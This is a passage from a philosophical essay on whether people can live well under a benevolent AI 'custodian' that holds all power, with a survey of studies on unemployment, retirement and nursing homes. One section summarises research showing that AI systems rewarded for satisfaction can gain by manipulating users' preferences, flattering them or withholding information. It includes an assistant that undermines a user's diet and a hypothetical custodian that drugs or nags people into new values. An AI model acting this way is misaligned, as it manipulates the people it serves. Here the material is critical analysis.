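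Many people will find this too weak. But they may be reacting partly to the injustice, since owning a man wrongs him however content he is. They may also doubt that anyone could be so thoroughly content. It seems best to accept that such a slave, if he existed, would be deprived rather than badly off, and to be very slow to believe that any actual person is like him.

In a 2015 paper, Tiberius and Daniel Haybron argue that government policies to promote wellbeing should promote what the people concerned see as good for them, without assuming any theory of wellbeing. Policies should take account of people's values, not just their preferences. This rule restrains a government that has to accept its citizens' values as they are, but it would restrain a custodian much less, since the custodian could first change what people see as good for them and then provide it.

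### May a custodian change people's values?

Tiberius sets four conditions for overriding someone's values for their own good: real harm, an ability to change, a suitable relationship and good knowledge. She is cautious because such help can damage friendships, make people feel disrespected and weaken their trust in professional helpers.

Ana's wish to share in governing does not seem harmful in the relevant sense. Tiberius's examples are people who are addicted to drugs or have joined a dangerous cult, whose values put their health and lives at risk. Ana's wish hurts her only because the custodian excludes her, and the custodian could end the hurt by letting her take part. Similarly, an employer who refuses to promote women can't use their frustration to justify taking away their ambition. If Ana grieved so deeply that she stopped eating, her value would endanger her, whoever was to blame.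 But the custodian should still consider giving her back some power before trying to change her.

The second condition would hardly restrain a custodian. A custodian with a drug that changed values could change almost anyone's values, though the new ones would still have to suit the person.

Whether the relationship is suitable is the most difficult question. It depends on several things:

- *Trust.* People need to believe that the helper has their interests at heart. Ana might reasonably suspect that the custodian wants her to stop caring about power because this would make her easier to rule.
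- *Intimacy.* Tiberius notes that many parents love their grown children but give poor advice because they still see them as the children they once were. A custodian that has always looked after Ana might make the same mistake. On the other hand, it might have observed her more closely than any friend has.
- *Shared lives.* A husband has more standing than most friends to criticise his wife's values because they have to live together and share each other's burdens. Ana depends on the custodian, but it does not depend on her and bears none of her losses.
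- *Skill in communication.* A tactful friend can say hard things in a way people can accept. The custodian could be extremely good at this, but if it could persuade Ana of anything, her agreement would tell us little about whether the advice was good.

A therapist can make up for knowing a patient less intimately by knowing more about psychology. A custodian might do the same, but that knowledge would not make up for a lack of trust.

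The custodian does best on the fourth condition, because it might predict Ana's response to a new life better than she could. But Tiberius advises helpers who are unsure what someone values to start with what nearly everyone values, such as health, pleasure, family, friendship, comfort and security. A custodian that followed only this advice would provide very well for Marta but might never notice why Ana was unhappy.

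Tiberius applies the conditions more strictly to more intrusive help. Advice and new options are the least intrusive, followed by withdrawing support, intervening directly, and finally coercion and force. If the custodian leaves seeds and tools at Ana's door, she can ignore them, so the custodian needs little justification. If it secretly gives her a drug that makes her love gardening, the conditions apply very strictly, and it would probably fail the ones on harm and trust.

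These conditions limit what a helper may do, but they don't settle whether the resulting values count once a person has them. A matchmaker may push two people into marriage for money, and they may still come to love each other. If Ana's new love of gardening suits her and survives her learning about the drug, fulfilling it could be good for her, even though the custodian should not have given her the drug. But its survival would count for little if the custodian had also shaped how she would react to the news.

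### How an AI can gain by changing what people want

A custodian might change people's values without meaning them any harm. Carroll and colleagues show how an AI system rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by changing what satisfies them. They start from the usual mathematical model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process. In this model, the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, moves to a new state, and receives a reward. The goal is to maximize the total reward.

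The usual model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can therefore earn a high reward from a person in one state and a low reward from the same person in another. If the system scores each step *t* by the person's state at that time, it tries to maximise the sum over all steps of

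*R*<sub>*θₜ*</sub>(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*).

The system's actions affect people's next cognitive states as well as the outside world. It can therefore raise the total either by giving people more of what they want or by making them want things that are easier to provide.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system's best policy is to change the person's preferences. In the simplest version, the person has two possible sets of preferences, and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy makes the change. The change may be very unpleasant at first, but a lasting gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

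In Ana's invented scores, her life under custody scores 8.1 points a year with her old values and 11.9 if she values gardening and chess instead of work and governing. Suppose the custodian can change her values by nagging her for two years, during which her life scores only 4 points a year. She loses 8.2 points over those two years, then gains 3.8 a year, so she makes up the loss in a little over two more years. A custodian that planned only three years ahead would leave her alone. One that planned thirty years ahead would nag her, because it would expect about 341 points from changing her values and 243 from leaving them as they are.

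Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified had she foreseen this.

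They argue that some existing training methods create similar incentives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time score each step by what the user wants at that step. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of answers they have already read, which rewards a chatbot for winning their approval by the end, even if it does so through flattery or by withholding information.

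Making a system plan only for the near future prevents influence that takes a long time or pays off late, but not harmful influence that works at once and whose costs all come later. A recommender that plans one step ahead may choose clickbait because it gets an immediate click, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust in the recommender.

The paper compares eight possible aims for such a system. The table applies them to Ana.

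| What the AI maximises | What this could mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by her values at that moment | It changes her if the gain outlasts the cost. |
| Satisfaction with everything that happened, by her final values | It changes her however much she objects at first. |
| Satisfaction by her initial values | It keeps serving the engineer, even if she loses interest in engineering on her own. |
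| Satisfaction by the values she would have had without its influence | It has to work out what she would have come to care about. |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her values develop | It may be unable to help her much, since most help changes people a little. |
| Immediate satisfaction only | It makes no long plan to change her, but may flatter or distract her. |
| Satisfaction by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which values are correct. |
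| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of values she could have | It may have to do nothing. |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that, even with full knowledge of people's preferences, every aim either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. They also point out that two cases can have the same mathematical structure and still seem very different. A system that makes a boy practise scales until he comes to love music could have the same pattern of rewards as one that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. We approve of the first but not the second because of what we think about music and conspiracy theories, or about how each change happens.

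Several of these aims compare what the system does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That comparison is unclear under custody, because doing nothing could mean either leaving Ana under custody or never taking control. Keeping the council closed also influences her values, even if the custodian never acts on her mind directly, since people tend to lose interest in what they can never do.

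A better theory of wellbeing would not remove the incentive to change people's values either. If the custodian maximised value fulfilment as Tiberius defines it, instead of clicks or smiles, it would have to give people values that suited their emotions and that they really fulfilled. This rules out the crudest kinds of manipulation, but the custodian would still have a reason to make Ana into someone with more fulfilment if it could. It would probably encourage values it could help her fulfil without giving up any power. Even if a life is good according to the theory, that does not make it acceptable for someone else to choose that life for a person by changing them.

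### People born under custody

Suppose Ana's granddaughter Ines is born under the mildest kind of custody. She values family, music, comfort, gardening and chess as much as Ana did after her change, and fulfils those values to the same degree. Her life scores 11.9 points out of a possible 15, or 79 per cent. Unlike Ana, she has never run a waterworks or sat on a council, and has never wanted to.

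On Tiberius's theory, Ines's lack of power frustrates none of her values, because she never valued governing. Being excluded from the council is no more a failure for her than not being an astronaut is for someone who never wanted to be one.

Ines might still be missing a better life, but it is hard to say which life to compare with hers. Custody has probably affected which people met and when they had children, so if it had never begun, she would probably not have existed. We can instead imagine that the custodian gave up its power soon after her birth. She might then have found deep satisfaction in public work, or had a job she disliked and less time for music. So on Tiberius's theory, the loss depends on what she would have come to care about, and for someone like Marta there might be no loss.

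Ines may also have needs she can't name. If she is often restless, and seems energetic only when a neighbour really needs her, being needed may suit her better than anything she now values. One could offer her real responsibility, perhaps in a valley whose residents run their own water supply, and see whether she liked it. But if she did, this would not prove that she had been missing it all along, because people come to love many things they were happy without, as parents often do with raising children.

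Raibley's theory allows more criticism, but not of Ines's indifference to politics, because his model of robust agency leaves people free to care about other things. She can realise her values in gardening and music through her own activity. If we give no points for comfort that the custodian provides, she scores 9.9, the same as her grandmother when free.

The criticism has to be about how Ines holds her values and what she is able to do. A robust agent's values respond to experience. Ines may never have tried anything that would test hers, especially if the custodian kept her from learning how people once governed themselves. She may also be less able to judge independently, because she has never had to disagree with anyone who had power over her. She may be poorly prepared for setbacks, since the custodian has always dealt with them. The custodian could reduce the first two problems by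 educating her honestly and letting her argue with it. The third would remain as long as the custodian prevented every serious failure.

It is less clear that these criticisms are subjectivist. Raibley associates the clearest subjective theories with actualism, which relies on people's actual attitudes, not those they would have under ideal conditions. By that standard, whether a criticism is subjectivist depends on why a missing ability counts against Ines. If she needs to cope with setbacks to protect the family and garden she loves, the criticism appeals to her own values. But it relies on a general standard for agents if independent judgement is supposed to be good for her even though she neither cares about it nor needs it for anything she cares about.

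Raibley could try to derive that standard from valuing itself. People expect to have reasons for what they value and accept that they can be wrong about it. So if Ines values gardening, she is committed to taking some notice of evidence about whether it suits her. A subjectivist therefore has reason to object if the custodian hides such evidence from her. But this does not show that she needs a wide range of values, or the skills to run a town she has no wish to run.

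The difficulty is greatest for someone born under futility. Such a man might value only warmth, rest and company, and have all of them without having to do anything. On the value-fulfilment theory, his life could be good, because he fulfils nearly everything he values. But he does very little to realise his values himself, so on Raibley and Tiberius's joint theory, as the University of Kansas describes it, his life lacks much of what matters most. That would be a criticism by his own standards if he wanted to do more for himself, but if he does not, and never would, the requirement that he act for himself comes only from the theory.

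## What studies of people provided for without control have found

Judgements of Ana's life have so far rested on arguments and invented figures, but some of the disagreement is about facts: whether losing control hurts people who remain comfortable, whether their values adapt to the loss, and whether acting on one's values benefits people in ways that pleasure does not.

Researchers have studied many people who live on what others provide, including retirees, dependent spouses, unemployed people and nursing-home residents. Nobody has studied a group that permanently lacked all power. Even nursing-home residents can complain to their families, and unemployed people can hope for a job. But each group has lost something that Ana also loses under custody.

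### Unemployment, life satisfaction and mood

The widest comparison of such groups is *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It reviews studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states to see how people might fare if AI did most of the work. It distinguishes people's mood during the day from their satisfaction with life. A hedonist cares mainly about mood, but satisfaction with life probably also reflects whether people are succeeding at what they value.

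Losing a job lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows the longer people are out of work. Studies of plant closures suggest that unemployment causes this harm, since everyone loses their job in a closure, including people who were well before.

Some research nevertheless finds that the average daily mood of unemployed people is about the same as that of people with jobs, because many people don't enjoy work much and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Suppose a man with a job rates his mood at 5 out of 10 during eight hours of work and at 8 during eight free hours. An unemployed man might enjoy his free time less, rating his mood at 6.5, but have sixteen hours of it. Both men would average 6.5.

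Tiberius and Raibley would expect something similar for Ana, whose days could be pleasant while her life went worse. But average mood can hide severe suffering in a minority. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues discuss, people who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79 per cent higher risk of death in the year of the closure, and an 11 per cent higher risk twenty years later. The closures also raised the risk of suicide and of death from alcohol-related disease, and a hedonist can count all of these effects as harm.

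It is less clear how much of the harm from unemployment would occur under custody. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that work gives people five things besides money: daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money cannot plan their lives. An Australian study that compared the two explanations found that financial strain predicted distress best. Status, daily structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. Custody removes the financial strain completely. Financial strain may also help explain why plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets, though they also have different attitudes to work.

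Much of the remaining harm may come from shame. A German study found that unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age and became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the age of early retirement. Reaching these ages gave people no new power or purpose, but others no longer expected them to work.

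Tiberius could add that unemployed people who retired no longer expected themselves to earn a living. If an unemployed man thinks people of working age should earn a living, he fails by his own standard until he retires at sixty-five. On her theory, his life may really improve when that standard stops applying to him.

Under custody, hardly anyone would have a job that others depended on, so the shame of not having one would probably fade. A British study found that unemployment harms people less when their partners, or neighbours of the same sex, are also out of work. The studies of unemployment are therefore weak evidence that powerlessness itself makes people dissatisfied, though they are good evidence that people can be dissatisfied with their lives while their days are pleasant enough.

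### Leaving work by choice or under pressure

Retirees also live without jobs, and most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent, declined and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for about 5 per cent. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. But it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of those who fared worst.

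The main exception is people who did not want to stop working. Between 20 and 30 per cent of workers say that something forced them to retire, such as ill health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. Their physical and mental wellbeing is worse than that of people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for differences in health, income and type of job. Their wellbeing declines much as it does in unemployment.

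A study of mothers found a similar pattern. How well they were doing depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with mothers who went out to work because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. The contrast is like that between Ana, who misses her work, and her sister Marta, who doesn't. But misery may also change what people say they wanted. A retiree who is unhappy for other reasons may look back and decide that the firm pushed him out.

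These results could mean that having a choice is good for people in itself, or only that people who can choose usually end up with what they value. The studies do not separate the two explanations, because someone who retires early to work on his garden has both the choice and the garden. Either way, the findings suggest that custody would be hardest on people who lived through the change to it. They are much weaker evidence about Ana's granddaughter Ines, who never had a job to lose.

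In several American and Swedish studies of lottery winners, between 85 and 89 per cent kept working after they won. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one American study. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if they already had a rewarding job. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to work shorter hours. So they valued their jobs for more than the pay, but they also valued time off. In custody, Ana would have unlimited time off but no job to return to.

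Other activities can replace part of what work provides. Older people who volunteer tend to have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better health. These benefits appear with as little as one hour of volunteering a week and are greater when the volunteers feel appreciated. This is encouraging for life under public powerlessness, where people could run choirs and teach one another chess, although volunteers who wanted to help people in need would have little to do.

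Retirement can do harm even when people welcome it. Researchers who compared countries with different retirement ages found that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, which gives some support to Krook's fear that people who hand over their decisions will lose the ability to make them. Retirement also slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but it often increases it for those leaving physically hard jobs with little freedom. A change that harmed Ana greatly might therefore benefit someone who had spent thirty years on a production line.

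### Living on a spouse's or a state's money

Financially dependent spouses rely on a provider who could stop providing. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that having a job makes women more likely to leave a marriage if they are unhappy in it, but not if they are satisfied. Dependence therefore does the most harm when the marriage is bad. It is also risky in the long run. Among couples who divorce after the age of fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children.

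Married men feel more psychological discomfort when they depend entirely on their wives' income than when both partners earn about the same. The discomfort could come from being in someone else's power or from the belief that a husband ought to earn. If the belief is the cause, men might not mind living in the custody of a superintelligence, because nobody would expect them to earn more than it does.

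The Gulf states come closer to providing for a whole people. In 2001, most of them employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. These jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, and many young citizens have chosen to wait for a government job rather than take a private one. This suggests that people can live contentedly for decades on what a state provides. But the comparison is with private employees, whose jobs are harder and less secure, and not with people who have more control over their government.

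After the oil price fell in the 2010s, some Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often met protests with repression. Citizens who had lived well on the state's money had little power to defend their way of life. This is a good reason to fear dependence, and it fits Raibley's point about being ready for setbacks, but it is not evidence that dependence made people's lives worse while the money lasted.

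### Experiments in nursing homes

Nursing-home residents live something like a managed private life, because the staff feed them, look after them and often decide when they get up. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) reports the best-known experiment on whether more control helps them. One group of residents heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, had more freedom to make choices, and each looked after a plant. The other group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of wellbeing.

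Eighteen months later, nurses still rated that group more highly, and fewer of its members had died. The difference in deaths made the study famous, but the published analysis contained an error. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, an article in a care-industry trade publication, quotes the correction, in which the researchers describe the result as "only marginally significant" and call for a more cautious interpretation. By then other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times. The psychologist James Coyne thinks that any effect on mortality in such a small study was probably spurious.

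The original experiment has weaknesses too. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* gives the number of residents as 91, but the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, records data on only 45 and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Langer and Rodin also assigned one whole floor of the home to each treatment, so a kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could have caused the difference. Even if the treatments caused it, part of the difference may have arisen because the comparison group felt worse after hearing that the staff were in charge of them.

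A small later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, repeated the idea. In it, 14 residents heard a message about the home's commitment to caring for them, while others heard one about their own choices and responsibilities. The second message led residents to report more control, and they then scored higher on self-esteem and felt competence. More control could plausibly have these effects, but a person can feel more competent without being happier.

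In 1976, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visitor came and how long the visit lasted. Others had no say but knew the times in advance, a third group received visits at random, and a fourth had none. The residents who controlled the visits did better than those with random visits or none, but so did the residents who only knew when to expect them. Both groups may therefore have benefited from having something to look forward to, which a reliable custodian could provide without giving up any control.

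Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents between two and three and a half years after the experiment. The two groups that had gained from the visits had lost those benefits and declined sharply once the study ended, while the others had changed little. Few people took part, so the result may be partly chance, but it suggests that losing something good can leave people worse off than never having had it. If so, Ana would suffer more from custody than Ines, and a custodian that gave people a little power and then took it back might do more harm than one that never offered any.

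*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) has since combined 30 reports covering 2,668 people. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have higher wellbeing. The correlation was 0.33, so differences in autonomy accounted for about 11 per cent of the differences in wellbeing. Residents who felt more controlled tended to have lower wellbeing, but the correlation was only −0.16. The correlation was stronger for psychological wellbeing, at −0.28, and close to zero for physical wellbeing.

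These correlations do not prove that autonomy makes people happier, since cheerful residents may notice more choices and healthier residents may have more of them. The measures also overlap with wellbeing, because some "autonomy" scores include how close people feel to others, and some "control" scores include a lack of drive, a common symptom of depression. The review found only two randomised trials. Increasing residents' experience of autonomy reduced their anxiety in one trial and made them more physically active in the other.

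Many residents said they wanted to choose their food, make their own beds and have the staff knock before coming in, and they resented having to go to bed at six in the evening. But many were glad to give up some tasks, such as cooking, and one told an interviewer, "of course I am dependent. And that is a feeling of safety." Residents who felt more autonomous were more willing to rely on the staff, with a correlation of 0.39. So people can dislike having others run their day without minding that others provide for them. This supports the view that a managed private life would be harder on people than public powerlessness, although no study has compared the two directly.

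### How people adjust to what they have lost

*Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* describes earlier research which found that older people can feel autonomous while relying on others, and that their idea of independence changes as their bodies decline. A woman who once thought independence meant running her own house may later think it means deciding when to have her bath.

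People do not adjust to every loss so well. Unemployed people become less satisfied the longer they are out of work, and a German study found that the effects lasted at least five years after they found a job again. An American study using the same methods had cast doubt on any lasting effect. Unemployed people may adjust less well than retired people because they are still looking for work, and so have reason to go on wanting what they lack.

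In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Carsten Wrosch and colleagues found that people who found it easier to let go of goals they could not reach, or to take up new ones, tended to report higher wellbeing. New goals seemed to help people who had trouble letting go of old ones. This fits Ana's scores, in which she gained from her new hobbies even if she still missed her work.

Wrosch and Gregory Miller later followed 97 adolescent girls for 19 months. Girls with more symptoms of depression at the start became better at giving up unreachable goals, and those who improved then had fewer symptoms. Ana's grief might likewise help her give up on winning back her council seat. But she could still value having a share in governing, and custody would continue to frustrate that value.

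Suppose Ana rates her life at 5 out of 10 just after custody begins and at 8 ten years later. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) shows that many different changes could explain such a recovery. She might feel the loss less sharply or have stopped noticing it. She might have lowered her hopes, found other things to care about, or planned her walks to avoid the waterworks. Her friends might avoid mentioning the council. Or she might feel the same as she did at the start but call it an 8 because she thinks complaining would be ungrateful.

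Philosophers who disagree about adaptive values would judge these recoveries differently. If Ana has found other things to care about, Tiberius can say that her life has improved. If she has only learned to avoid reminders, she may be failing at the same values as before. If she has changed how she uses the scale, even a hedonist should say that nothing has improved. A researcher who saw only the two ratings could not tell which had happened.

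Comfort might also change people's values in ways that make custody harder to bear. Ye, Bardi and Ng summarise their 2025 study of students starting university in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom in *Happiness may Shape What We Value*. Students who began with higher life satisfaction or self-esteem later cared more about new experiences or personal achievement. Values predicted later wellbeing only once, in Hong Kong, where students who cared more about success at the start later had more positive emotions. The patterns varied between the three places.

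If the same were true under custody, people whom the custodian kept happy might come to want more than it allowed them. But the students had just arrived somewhere full of opportunities, and their happiness may have made them more ambitious only because those opportunities were there. Happy people with fewer opportunities might settle for what they had.

### Acting on one's values from day to day

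The best direct test of whether fulfilling values improves wellbeing is a diary study by Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023), *Value fulfillment and well-being*. They recruited 184 people, with an average age of 27, from Europe, India and Türkiye. On nine evenings, participants rated how far they had acted in line with five kinds of value: self-direction, achievement, stimulation, pleasure and conformity. They also rated their mood, life satisfaction, motivation and sleep, as well as their stress, anxiety and depression. The researchers combined the first four ratings into a positive wellbeing score and the other three into a separate negative score.

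Most kinds of fulfilment went with higher wellbeing on the same day. Because same-day results can't show which came first, the researchers also checked whether fulfilment on one day predicted wellbeing on the next. Acting on self-direction, which includes choosing one's own goals, best predicted positive wellbeing. Pleasure and conformity predicted it less strongly, and only pleasure predicted less stress, anxiety and depression. Even for self-direction, the effect was small. A given difference in fulfilment predicted a difference only about a tenth as large in wellbeing the next day.

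The result for self-direction held when the researchers analysed all five values together. Acting independently therefore seems to benefit people beyond the pleasure they had that day. Self-direction is also the kind of value that a managed private life would frustrate most. But the improvements were in mood, satisfaction, motivation and sleep, so a hedonist can welcome the finding as advice on how to feel better the next day.

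Wellbeing also affected fulfilment. People who felt good one day were more successful the next day at achievement and at seeking new experiences. The paper's abstract reports the same for self-direction, but the detailed results do not support this. An earlier diary study by other researchers found that wellbeing predicted how far people lived by their values the next day, but that living by their values did not predict next-day wellbeing. Part of the link between wellbeing and fulfilment is therefore probably that people who feel well get more done. That would help Ana under public powerlessness, where good health and low stress could make her a better musician.

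Hanel and colleagues expected fulfilling a value to matter more to people who considered it important, but they found no reliable sign of this. Someone who thought self-direction very important seemed to gain about as much from a self-directed day as someone who cared little about it. This result fits poorly with the argument that custody harms people in proportion to what they value. With effects this small and only 184 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. But it doesn't support the weights in Ana's scores, at least as predictions of how she would feel.

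Tiberius and Raibley use importance to measure how much a success benefits a person, not to predict feelings, so neither a questionnaire about yesterday's mood nor a life-satisfaction scale can test their use of it. If the custodian fooled Ana with a staged town council, she might rate her life 9 out of 10. A hedonist and Tiberius could agree on every answer she gave and still disagree about how well her life was going.

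Better studies could settle some of the disputed facts. Besides asking people who have lost control how they feel, researchers could ask what they still care about, whether they succeed at it through their own efforts, and whether they would take back their old responsibilities. Researchers could then offer some of those responsibilities back and see who accepts.
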